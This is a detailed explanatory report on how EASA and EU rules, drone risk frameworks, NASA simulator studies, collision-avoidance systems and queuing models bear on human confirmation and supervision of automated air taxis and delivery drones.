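The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, which would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had reported that EASA planned it for 2026. The concept papers have already had some practical effect, because in 2023 EASA was using the first two to set special conditions for individual certification projects.

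### Level 3 in the proposed Issue 03

EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stored knowledge. Like Issue 02, it is non-binding guidance.

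mefby describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system does the watching in the person's place. Delegated oversight is close in spirit to run-time assurance, a design in which a simple, proven monitor watches a complex function and switches to a safe fallback when it leaves set limits.

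Remote oversight would suit an operations centre with several air taxis, but it depends on the quality of the alerts. If a faulty sensor shows a full battery, the software won't send a low-battery alert. The original MCAS had the same weakness. Alerts therefore need their own source of information, such as a second battery sensor that the diversion software doesn't use.

The proposed issue also includes the idea of net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally concentrated on what happens when a system fails and has given little credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower if a dedicated EASA board approved. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and no system could go below a set minimum level. The argument resembles Garmin's case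 for Emergency Autoland and, like that case, is much harder to make for an air taxi's everyday decisions. Companies could gather evidence by running the system alongside the real operation, which the paper calls shadow operations.

Level 3 air taxis are still not close to approval in Europe. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and no 3B systems until 2050. Forecasts that far ahead are little better than guesses, and these are hard to reconcile with Boeing and Wisk's plan for supervised flights from 2028. But they suggest that Wisk has a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, to prefer deterministic software, since it may avoid the wait.

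### How the EU's oversight duty reaches an aircraft

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, override or reverse its output and stop it "in a safe state". They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

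Article 14 requires people to confirm a decision beforehand in only one case, remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. The lawmakers evidently considered mandatory confirmation and limited it to that use. For other systems, oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves room for a veto window or for emergency action that a person can later reverse.

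A stop button can make an automated taxiing system brake, but an air taxi at 300 metres has no safe way to stop except by landing. Its "stop" command therefore has to mean something like "go to the nearest suitable pad". If the software that chooses the pad has gone wrong, the command must reach a different system.

Article 14 doesn't bind aircraft makers directly, because aviation is on a list of sectors with their own safety laws, to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply. One of those articles, Article 108, amends the EU's main aviation law. It requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Detect and avoid software clearly qualifies.

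In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation law, a change that *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes as narrow compared with what the regulation did for machinery. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. For AI in products that the Act regulates directly, the high-risk requirements start on 2 August 2028. Air taxi makers have no equivalent date, because the duty will apply to them only through aviation rules that the EU has yet to adopt.

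The phrase "take into account" in Article 108 is also weaker than "apply". This could matter for delegated oversight, since Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons, and a monitoring program is not a natural person. mefby reports that EASA designed both kinds of Level 3 oversight to satisfy Article 14. That is easy to accept for a person who responds to alerts, but for an automatic monitor it takes a generous reading, which the looser wording of Article 108 may allow. The EU will have to settle this before anyone can rely on 3B for passenger flights.

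### SORA and the JARUS scale for drones

For many drone flights in Europe, operators assess the risk of the whole operation before they assess the software. If a flight is too risky for the simplest category, they often use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities that drafts recommendations for drones.

Under SORA, the operator first describes the flight, then scores the danger to people on the ground based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower that score. A separate score covers the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Together the two scores give a level from I to VI, which determines how demanding the safety requirements are and how much proof each one needs. At low levels, the operator may only have to declare that it meets a requirement. At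 the highest levels, an independent body has to check that it does. If the risk on the ground is too high for SORA, the operator has to use a certification process closer to that for crewed aircraft.

A drone carrying a parcel over fields would therefore face lighter requirements than the same drone flying over a housing estate. The operator scores its own risk, but under EASA guidance the national authority assesses the safety case and may accept a SORA submission in whole or in part. The authority must then continue to oversee the operator.

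For at least one function, higher risk is a reason to give the machine more authority rather than to require more human control. As the level rises, SORA requires increasingly strong automatic protection against remote pilot mistakes that would take the drone outside its safe flight limits.

SORA grades an operation, so it can't show which of the drone's decisions a person should confirm. JARUS has a separate automation scale for how work is divided between person and machine, from manual operation (0) through assisted operation (1), task reduction (2), supervised automation (3) and management by exception (4) to full automation (5). At level 3 a person monitors the machine and can intervene. At level 4 the machine alerts the person when something goes wrong, and at level 5 nobody can intervene in real time.

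The parcel drone could be at level 5 for stabilising itself, level 4 for following its route and level 3 for releasing the parcel near a child. A coordinator with ten drones could hardly work at level 3 for all of them at once, so a company that claims this level for its whole fleet is probably describing level 4. JARUS's scale shows this difference more clearly than EASA's because it has separate levels for a person who watches the drone and one who waits for an alert.

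### Authority that a person can't use

A level shows who holds authority, but a person can hold authority without being able to use it. MCAS would have passed for Level 2 by the override test alone, because the Ethiopian Airlines crew had switches that cut it off, but they still died in the crash.

EASA agrees, saying in its September 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person needs a workable role, with training, alerts, an override and a way to recover. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. Its guidance also covers the explanations a system gives its users. A function hidden from pilots, like the original MCAS, would fail on those grounds, whatever its level.

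These safeguards work only if regulators test them under the conditions of the actual job. A supervisor who can reliably override a single air taxi may fail when supervising three, even with the same software, button and level. An approval should therefore state the number of aircraft per person, the shortest warning the person can expect and the state of the link, and it should lapse when any of these changes. Otherwise an operator could double the number of aircraft per supervisor and keep a Level 2 approval that was granted for the smaller number.

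Grading by risk matches how people in the industry think about AI. EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals in Europe on eight hypothetical uses of AI and found an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7, just above the midpoint. About two-thirds rejected at least one use. Respondents' main worries included the limits of AI performance, accountability and possible effects on safety. They feared, too, that people would lose skills as AI took over tasks. A strong majority wanted EASA and national authorities to regulate and supervise AI closely.

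The average is not very informative on its own because it combines very different uses. The two-thirds figure is more informative. Together with the middling average, it suggests that many respondents accepted some uses and refused others. But public acceptance of a use is not evidence that it is safe. EASA has also been preparing a survey of the general public, with automatic drone landing among its five scenarios, according to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*. Approval of any system will still depend on technical tests and certification, not on the survey's results.

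## Is there time for a person to confirm?

A supervisor's authority to approve a manoeuvre matters only if the approval can reach the aircraft in time. The deadline is the last safe moment, the latest point at which the aircraft can start the manoeuvre and still avoid the danger. Several things have to happen before then:

> Time to spare = time until the last safe moment − (detection + alerting + link to the person + the person's decision + link back to the aircraft)

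If the result is negative, a rule that requires confirmation leaves the aircraft flying towards the danger while it waits.

Suppose the parcel drone and a helicopter are closing at 90 metres per second, and the drone's sensors detect the helicopter at 2 kilometres. They would meet in about 22 seconds. If the drone needs 8 seconds to get out of the way, it must start within about 14 seconds. If the software takes 2 seconds to establish that the helicopter is real and on a collision course, and 1 second to raise the alert, and the link takes half a second each way, the flight coordinator has about 10 seconds to notice, decide and answer.

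These numbers are illustrative, and the detection range matters most. With detection at 1 kilometre, the drone would have only 11 seconds before the collision. The manoeuvre, detection, alert and link would take 12 seconds, leaving no time for the coordinator to look at the screen. A helicopter that broadcasts its position is much easier to deal with. If the drone picked up the signal at 20 nautical miles, the collision would be nearly seven minutes away.

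The US proposal for drones would often require a helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position to yield to drones. AVweb lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports. But a pilot can't yield to a small drone without seeing it, so the drone still needs to be able to avoid the helicopter.

A diversion for a low battery leaves far more time. Suppose the air taxi over Tampa Bay has enough charge for 14 more minutes, not counting its reserve, and the nearest pad is 4 minutes behind it. Each minute it flies on uses a minute of charge and adds a minute to the trip back, so it must turn back within 5 minutes. A supervisor could take a minute to check the weather at the pad and still have 4 minutes to confirm the diversion.

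### How quickly remote pilots respond

NASA has measured the human part of this calculation in simulators. In *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)*, Monk, Keeler and colleagues (2020) tested 16 active-duty remote pilots, each flying one simulated aircraft modelled on the MQ-9, a large military drone. Each of the four trials lasted about 45 minutes and included six scripted conflicts with other aircraft, while the pilots also handled chat messages, system failures and radio calls.

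The system gave cautions early enough for the pilot to choose a manoeuvre and coordinate it with air traffic control. It also gave resolution advisories, which were direct instructions such as "turn left" that the pilot had to carry out within five seconds. Pilots took about 17 seconds to respond to a caution but 2.89 seconds on average to respond to a first advisory. They met the five-second limit 97% of the time.

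The faster responses were possible because the software entered the manoeuvre for the pilots, who only had to click "Send". NASA added this feature after the smaller test described in Rorie, Sadler and colleagues (2019), *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results*. That test had five participants in each of its two parts and no background traffic or other tasks. Without the feature, pilots took about 4.5 seconds to respond to an instruction to climb or descend, 7.4 seconds for a turn and 9.1 seconds for both at once.

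In an earlier NASA simulation, pilots had to choose the manoeuvre themselves (Fern, 2016, *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*). They took 7.7 to 10.4 seconds on average to respond to an urgent warning, depending on the display, and 18 to 27 seconds to respond to an early caution. Some had a tool for testing possible headings and heights, and they used it for much longer when they knew there was time. A clear deadline on the screen might therefore speed up responses, but it might also make pilots think less before acting.

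These averages have very different consequences for the drone and the helicopter:

| What the person has to do | Average response | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Send a manoeuvre the software has already entered | 2.9 seconds | About 7 seconds |
| Enter a turn the software has specified | 7.4 seconds | About 3 seconds |
| Choose and enter a manoeuvre after a warning | 7.7 to 10.4 seconds | About 2.5 seconds, or just too late |
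| Choose a manoeuvre after a caution and coordinate it | 17 to 27 seconds | 7 to 17 seconds too late |

A coordinator could therefore confirm a manoeuvre that the software had prepared, but would have no time to discuss it with anyone.

Even this is optimistic. An operator has to plan for slow responses as well as average ones. NASA's pilots each had only one aircraft to watch, and they met several conflicts an hour. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, reports only about one resolution advisory per 7,250 flight hours in its busiest airspace. A coordinator who hasn't seen an alert for months, or is busy with another drone, will probably take longer than 2.9 seconds.

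### What extra time and better displays can do

More time doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) analysed how well 16 military pilots maintained a safety margin around other aircraft, called "well clear", with four different displays. When the display showed traffic and alerts but no guidance, the pilots were responsible for losing that margin in just under 20% of encounters. With coloured bands marking unsafe headings and heights, the figure was about 5%. None of the losses became a near collision.

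Warnings of less than 20 seconds were often too short, and pilots lost the margin in 40 of 75 such encounters. Most of those losses happened because the other aircraft manoeuvred late, so they are weak evidence about the pilots' skill. Beyond 20 seconds, extra warning made little difference. Pilots using the basic display had time to act when they got 70 to 80 seconds of warning, but they still lost the margin in 9 of 36 encounters because they didn't have enough help in choosing what to do.

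The well clear standard also shows how late the parcel drone detects the helicopter. For two aircraft at similar heights and on course to pass close together, the margin is lost when this quantity falls below 35 seconds:

> (r² − D²) / (r × v)

Here r is the distance between them, v is their closing speed and D is 4,000 feet, or about 1,220 metres. With r at 2,000 metres and v at 90 metres per second, the result is 14 seconds. By this standard, which NASA tested with large uncrewed aircraft, the drone has lost normal separation before it detects the helicopter, though its 8-second manoeuvre can still prevent a collision.

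Monk and colleagues found a similar problem with aircraft that didn't broadcast their position. Their simulated radar reached 6.7 nautical miles, while broadcast signals reached 20. In 37 of 65 radar-only encounters, the caution became an advisory before the pilot had manoeuvred. These cautions lasted 16 seconds on average, slightly less than the pilots usually needed. Pilots lost the margin in 35% of radar-only encounters that began with a caution, compared with 5% for broadcasting aircraft, though the losses were minor.

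A longer-range sensor would therefore help human confirmation more than a faster pilot would. A suggested manoeuvre helps too. *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* (Rorie and Fern, 2015) also describes a simulation in which nine pilots needed only two or three seconds to enter a manoeuvre when a single suggestion was already loaded, but about eight or nine seconds with either of two less helpful displays.

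However, a pilot who sends a prepared manoeuvre within three seconds has hardly had time to assess it. NASA's pilots had also been told to comply. Their quick clicks show that they could carry out an order in time, but not that they could catch a bad one.

A veto window avoids one weakness of this arrangement, because the drone still acts if nobody answers. The formula gives the window's maximum length. In the helicopter example, the coordinator could have up to 10 seconds to object before the drone turned. Auto GCAS similarly waits until the last safe moment to pull up.

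### Why airliners are automating the response

Airline pilots have no remote link to delay them, but they also struggle to respond correctly to collision warnings. The collision avoidance system TCAS issues its advisories when a possible collision is 15 seconds away near the ground and up to 35 seconds away at high altitude. EUROCONTROL used radar recordings to assess how pilots responded to initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. After eight seconds, pilots were following only 55% of them correctly. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction.

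Some of those responses may have been good enough to prevent a collision, since a weak climb is better than none. But TCAS calculates its instructions assuming that pilots will follow them, so it can't protect people as well when they don't. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership, therefore studied linking TCAS to the autopilot on all types of airliner.

Airbus already offers this link. If the autopilot is on when an advisory sounds, the aircraft can fly the manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it. According to EUROCONTROL, about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft were operating with the function by September 2021. The function can start the manoeuvre after three seconds with an acceleration of 0.15g, or after five seconds with 0.25g. Acting sooner allows a gentler manoeuvre, which would matter on an air taxi carrying a sick passenger.

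Delay can injure people even when the aircraft don't collide. In 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided over Japan after the 747's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. Both aircraft made late, violent manoeuvres that prevented a collision but injured 100 people.

### ACAS X and automatic manoeuvres

ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems, uses a table that engineers calculate in advance instead of the fixed rules in TCAS. They model how aircraft might move, then weigh the harm of a collision against that of an unnecessary or disruptive alert. During a flight, the software estimates the other aircraft's position and speed about once a second and looks up the best action, which may be to do nothing.

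The family includes these versions:

| Version | Intended aircraft | Status in EUROCONTROL's April 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Xa | Airliners | Approved for use in Europe |
| Xo | Airliners in special operations, such as close parallel approaches | Approved for use in Europe |
| Xu | Remotely piloted aircraft | Standards published; not yet approved in Europe |
| sXu | Small drones with a wingspan below 50 feet | Standards published; not yet approved in Europe |
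| Xr | Helicopters | Standards in preparation |
| Xp | Private aircraft | Possible future version |

Xu and sXu allow automatic responses, so the aircraft can carry out an advisory without waiting for a remote pilot. Xa gives the crew instructions to follow, and Airbus's autopilot link was not yet available for Xa when the guide was published.

One reason for the difference is that remote pilots have to act over a link that adds delay and can fail. Another is that drones often need to turn to avoid a collision, and turns took NASA's pilots longest to enter by hand. TCAS is designed for aircraft that can climb at 2,500 feet a minute, but many drones can't, so Xu also uses horizontal manoeuvres.

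Xu's instructions also change quickly. In tests before the study by Monk and colleagues, the target heading sometimes changed every second, so the researchers limited changes to one every five seconds. Pilots still received four or five headings in a typical horizontal advisory. They met the 2.5-second limit for follow-up advisories only 70% of the time and complied with about half of the new headings. Many ignored an update because they were already turning in the right direction. A later version of the software changed the heading less often, but confirming each change would still be a poor use of a pilot's attention.

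An automatic response also makes the system's safety easier to estimate. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2023), in *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, built a model that includes a remote pilot's awareness, decisions, delays and strength of response. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (2024), their later paper, explains how heavily safety results for ACAS Xu depend on such assumptions. If the aircraft responds by itself, engineers still have to model its sensors and performance, but they don't have to guess how quickly a pilot will respond.

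The main argument against automatic responses is that the aircraft will respond to false alerts. EUROCONTROL describes cases in which TCAS mistook its own aircraft for an intruder and issued an advisory. It also says that pilots cannot tell in real time whether an advisory is false, and it expects them to follow it. A remote pilot with the same data could not tell either. Human confirmation could catch a false alert only if the pilot had independent information, such as a camera view, and enough time to use it.

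Xu still involves the remote pilot. It first shows the pilot which headings to avoid, and gives a direct instruction only if the conflict gets worse. Xr has a similar mode, which gives a caution about 90 seconds before the closest approach and an instruction about 30 seconds before, according to NASA (2023). For an air taxi, the caution could belong to the human-confirmed tier and the instruction to the emergency tier, so a decision to turn away from a helicopter would move from the first tier to the second as time ran out.

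A standard doesn't guarantee that aircraft will carry the system. The European Union (2025) requires TCAS or Xa on larger turbine aeroplanes but exempts uncrewed aircraft, so regulators would have to require Xu or an equivalent separately.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Automatic manoeuvres raise the question of whose instruction takes priority when a person and a machine disagree. The answer was still unclear in aviation on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at the same height near Überlingen, Germany.

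The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About 36 seconds before the collision, as they were descending, TCAS instructed them to climb. One crew member pointed this out, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. According to Learmount's account for FlightGlobal, the controller repeated the order to descend seven seconds after the TCAS instruction, and this may have confirmed the crew's decision. TCAS later instructed them to increase their climb. Meanwhile the Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction and descended too. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), records that the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

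The controller did not know what TCAS had told the crews. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an aviation safety reference article, warns that pilots may assume a controller knows about an advisory and has found a better solution, when controllers learn of it only once a pilot reports it. The Boeing's crew reported their descent with only seconds left.

The rules were also unclear. MiGFlug's blog post *Überlingen* says the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean the controller had priority. The post quotes the German investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. In November 2003 ICAO changed its rules to give TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds EUROCONTROL's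 caveat that basic needs, such as avoiding the ground, still come first.

Either aircraft could have descended safely if the other had climbed. TCAS had coordinated the two manoeuvres, and the controller's instruction broke that coordination. But TCAS also failed, because the version on board did not detect that both aircraft were descending or reverse its instructions while they remained within 100 feet of each other vertically.

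Engineers later fixed this weakness. If a crew is obeying its advisory but the other aircraft doesn't cooperate, the newer version can tell that crew to change direction. In encounters between two equipped aircraft, it does so only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain before the closest approach, because pilots need time to respond. An aircraft that responded automatically could in principle change direction sooner.

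If two air taxis have agreed that one will climb and the other will descend, a supervisor who stops the climb may put both in danger. This is a strong argument against letting a supervisor cancel a coordinated manoeuvre halfway through. Boeing's concept sensibly lets the supervisor order a return to course only after the manoeuvre. An exception could be justified for an obstacle that neither aircraft can detect, but the supervisor would then need a command that makes both choose a new manoeuvre together.

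### Plans for a lost link

When the link fails, confirmation becomes impossible however much time remains. The air taxi with five minutes to turn back is then in the same position as the drone with ten seconds to avoid a helicopter. Operators therefore have to decide in advance what the aircraft will do:

| Plan | When it works well | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone is near its base and has plenty of charge | A headwind would drain the battery on the way back |
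| Hold | The link is likely to return within seconds | The link stays down and the battery runs low |
| Land | The drone is over an empty field | The drone is over a road or playground |
| Continue | The air taxi is near a pad that is expecting it | The pad closes after the link fails |

A person who approves such a plan before takeoff is approving a general rule, before knowing the circumstances in which the aircraft will apply it. For example, someone who approved "land immediately" while picturing farmland hasn't really agreed to a landing in a school playground.

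Operators can reduce this problem by changing the plan as the flight progresses. A supervisor might approve a return to St. Petersburg for the first part of the air taxi's trip and a landing at Tampa for the rest. The plan can also contain conditions. The drone could return only if it had enough charge for the measured headwind, and otherwise fly to a landing site the operator had already checked.

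However, more options make the aircraft harder for others to predict. If an air taxi always continues to its destination, controllers know which airspace and pad to keep clear, but if it chooses among six pads using its own weather and battery data, they may have to keep the routes to all six clear. Air taxis near a busy airport therefore need simpler plans or an independent way to announce their choice, while a drone over farmland can have more freedom.

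The aircraft also needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. A drone that turns back after one second without a link might abandon its delivery each time it passes behind a building. If it waits 30 seconds at 20 metres per second, it travels 600 metres before it starts its lost-link plan. Operators could let it continue at first, then slow down or hold if the route ahead is safe, and return only after a longer interruption. The drone must still avoid a collision at once, regardless of these delays or its lost-link plan.

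A restored link can also cause problems. Suppose a coordinator orders the drone to turn left, away from a crane, just as the link drops. The order arrives 20 seconds later, when a left turn would take the drone into a building. Commands therefore need an expiry time, and the drone should report its position and current plan before it accepts new commands.

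## Do supervisors notice and correct a machine's mistakes?

Confirmation and override help only if the supervisor recognises a bad proposal and can still do something about it. If an air taxi's software proposes diverting to a pad that closed ten minutes ago, and the supervisor approves within five seconds because the last 200 proposals were fine, the confirmation arrives in time but does not make the flight safer.

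Complacency is psychologists' term for checking reliable automation less and less. Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. A supervisor who misses a draining battery because no warning sounded makes an error of omission, while one who approves a machine's proposed diversion to a closed pad makes an error of commission.

Both habits are understandable. If the software is right 999 times in 1,000, a supervisor who approves everything unread is right just as often and saves a lot of effort. The better the software gets, the less often checking finds a mistake.

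### Routine performance and recovery from failure

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. With more automation, routine performance improved (+0.51), but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over (−0.34). *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains that researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

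Awareness of the situation also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29). This measure included errors of commission, in which people followed wrong advice without noticing. But of the 11 experiments with data on awareness, five found that it fell, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

Recovery worsened most when the software went from analysing the situation to choosing the action (−0.90). Only six experiments made that comparison, and not all of them measured recovery, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a decline is plausible, because people may understand a situation better when they have had to choose what to do about it. This supports ECA and IFALPA's demand that software offer pilots options instead of a single answer. However, choosing takes time, and NASA's remote pilots responded several seconds faster when the software had already entered one manoeuvre.

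Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and none had practised dealing with failures beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. In these experiments, participants recovered from failures by doing the task by hand. Wisk's supervisors could not do that however alert they were, so the results on awareness are more relevant to them than the results on recovery.

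### One pilot with one, three or five aircraft

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested military drone pilots with one, three and five simulated aircraft. In each 40-minute session, the pilots had to send aircraft to circle over targets for four or five minutes at a time and resolve six scripted conflicts with other traffic.

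| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which the safety margin was lost | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average response to a caution | 16 seconds | 20 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Average time off course after a conflict | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Average time circling longer than needed | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Average number of targets completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

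The pilots kept their aircraft apart almost as well with five aircraft as with one. Only one of the three losses of separation happened because a pilot responded too late. In the other two, the pilot avoided the conflict but returned to course too soon.

They did much worse at things that no alert prompted them to do. No alert sounded when a conflict was over or when an aircraft had circled for long enough, so they left aircraft off course or circling while they dealt with others. Noticing a bad proposal is more like noticing that an aircraft has circled for long enough than like noticing a conflict, because no alarm sounds when a proposal is wrong.

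When two aircraft had conflicts at once, pilots took about 17 seconds to respond to the one on their main display and about 30 seconds to respond to the other. Some didn't notice the other conflict until its caution became a more urgent warning. Pilots said three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage.

Boeing has also proposed a limit of three air taxis per supervisor. Wisk and NASA have since simulated one supervisor overseeing three autonomous aircraft, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. They measured task delays, workload and awareness, but the announcement gave no results.

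### Ninety parcel drones or twelve air taxis

Experiments with delivery drones have used much larger fleets. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied six pilots from the delivery company Wing, who supervised simulated drones around Dallas. Each pilot spent an hour with about 30 drones in the air and another hour with an average of 62 or 90, depending on the week. Body sensors and eye trackers never indicated an overload, and the pilots felt underloaded. They answered more than 92% of questions about the situation correctly. The researchers concluded that their results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft mean worse performance.

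That percentage barely reflects a serious lapse in monitoring the weather. Late in each session, the weather worsened enough that the pilot should have paused launches. Although the pilots knew roughly when a weather update was due, with the smaller fleets four of the six hadn't reacted a little over two minutes after the change, and three still hadn't after five and a half minutes. Only two of the 18 questions in a session depended on noticing the weather, so a pilot who missed the change could still have scored 89%.

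The pilots did better with the larger fleet, probably because they had learned to expect the weather change. The scripted events were bad weather and approaching aircraft, not mistakes by the drones. The study is good evidence that one person can watch dozens of working drones without being overwhelmed, but it hardly tests whether that person would catch a faulty one. *FleetScape* (2026) sets a harder test, in which pilots supervise 5, 10 or 15 drones whose satellite positioning sometimes fails. The researchers pause the simulation and ask the pilots why particular drones have stopped.

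Air taxis have proved much more demanding to supervise. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) describes an earlier NASA experiment in which 12 licensed pilots managed either four or twelve simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. When managing twelve, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale. Even with four, they often made mistakes such as using the wrong callsign.

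The difference is how much work each aircraft creates. A northbound air taxi needed seven calls to air traffic control, while Wing's drones needed none. Saephan and Sadler estimated that a fleet of twelve air taxis would generate about 210 calls an hour. Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* that the number of delivery drones affected workload only slightly compared with other visual and mental demands. Commercial UAV News reported that research presented to a NASA working group in 2025 identified communication as the main cause of changes in workload. An approved number of aircraft per person is therefore of little use without knowing how many calls and interventions each aircraft requires.

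People also struggle with problems that arise together. NASA researchers quoted by Aerospace America found that operators could focus on only one issue at a time, and said that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task". In a wildfire simulation described in Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, certified pilots coped with four large aircraft but performed worse when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when two intruders appeared far apart at the same time.

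Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports on military field exercises in which one commander at a time directed more than 100 ground robots and small drones. The commanders often crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time but still completed their missions. However, an air taxi can't simply stop for those minutes as a ground robot can, because staying in the air uses up its battery.

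### How long a request waits

A supervisor who is alert and competent still can't answer two requests at once. Saephan and Sadler estimate the resulting delays with the M/M/1 queue, a simple standard model. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that handling times vary randomly around an average, and that one person answers them all. The average wait before the person starts on a request is then:

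> Average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number the supervisor could handle in an hour of non-stop work.

Suppose each aircraft asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes on average, so μ is 30. With three aircraft, the average wait is 3 / (30 × 27) of an hour, or about 13 seconds. With 20 aircraft, it is 20 / (30 × 10) of an hour, or 4 minutes.

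| Aircraft | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait | Requests not resolved within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 13 seconds | 11% |
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 19% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 43% |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes | 66% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 92% |

At 30 aircraft, requests arrive as fast as the supervisor can handle them, and in the model the queue grows without limit. Real waits would be somewhat shorter than those in the bottom rows, because an aircraft already waiting for an answer is unlikely to send another request.

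The last column includes handling time, which matters for the air taxi with a draining battery because it had five minutes to turn back. With 20 aircraft per supervisor, the supervisor's answer would come too late 43% of the time. With three aircraft, it would still be late 11% of the time, mostly because some requests take much longer than two minutes to handle.

Saephan and Sadler's own figures are for radio calls, which are shorter but far more frequent. As the fleet grew from four air taxis to twelve, the average wait rose from 6 to 56 seconds, and the share of time the pilot was busy rose from 28% to 80%. They assumed that the pilot switches between calls instantly, so real delays would be longer.

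Earlier research suggests that people perform worst when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. The supervisor with 20 aircraft is busy 67% of the time, which falls between those limits, yet requests wait four minutes on average. Operators setting fleet sizes therefore need to compare the wait with the time each decision allows, as well as ask whether supervisors feel overworked.

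### When every aircraft asks at once

The model assumes that one aircraft's request doesn't make another's more likely, which stops being true when a thunderstorm closes the pads at Tampa.

If 20 aircraft send a supervisor requests at the same moment and each request takes two minutes, the last aircraft waits 38 minutes and the average wait is 19 minutes, compared with 4 minutes in the model. Only two aircraft get an answer within five minutes. Even a supervisor with three aircraft would finish the third request after six minutes, a minute too late if each aircraft had five minutes to turn back. An operator that gets very few requests on an average day could still be unable to handle many at once.

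On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, so some answers came late. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

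Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A storm or blackout can thus increase requests while weakening the links that carry the answers. An analysis from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Air taxis waiting for the same few pads could have the same problem, and answering requests in order of arrival could make it worse.

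Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It has also been updating the fleet's software to give cars more context about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. An air taxi can't pull over, so the closest equivalent would be to let the supervisor make one decision for the whole group, such as closing Tampa to all arrivals. Software would then assign each aircraft a different pad.

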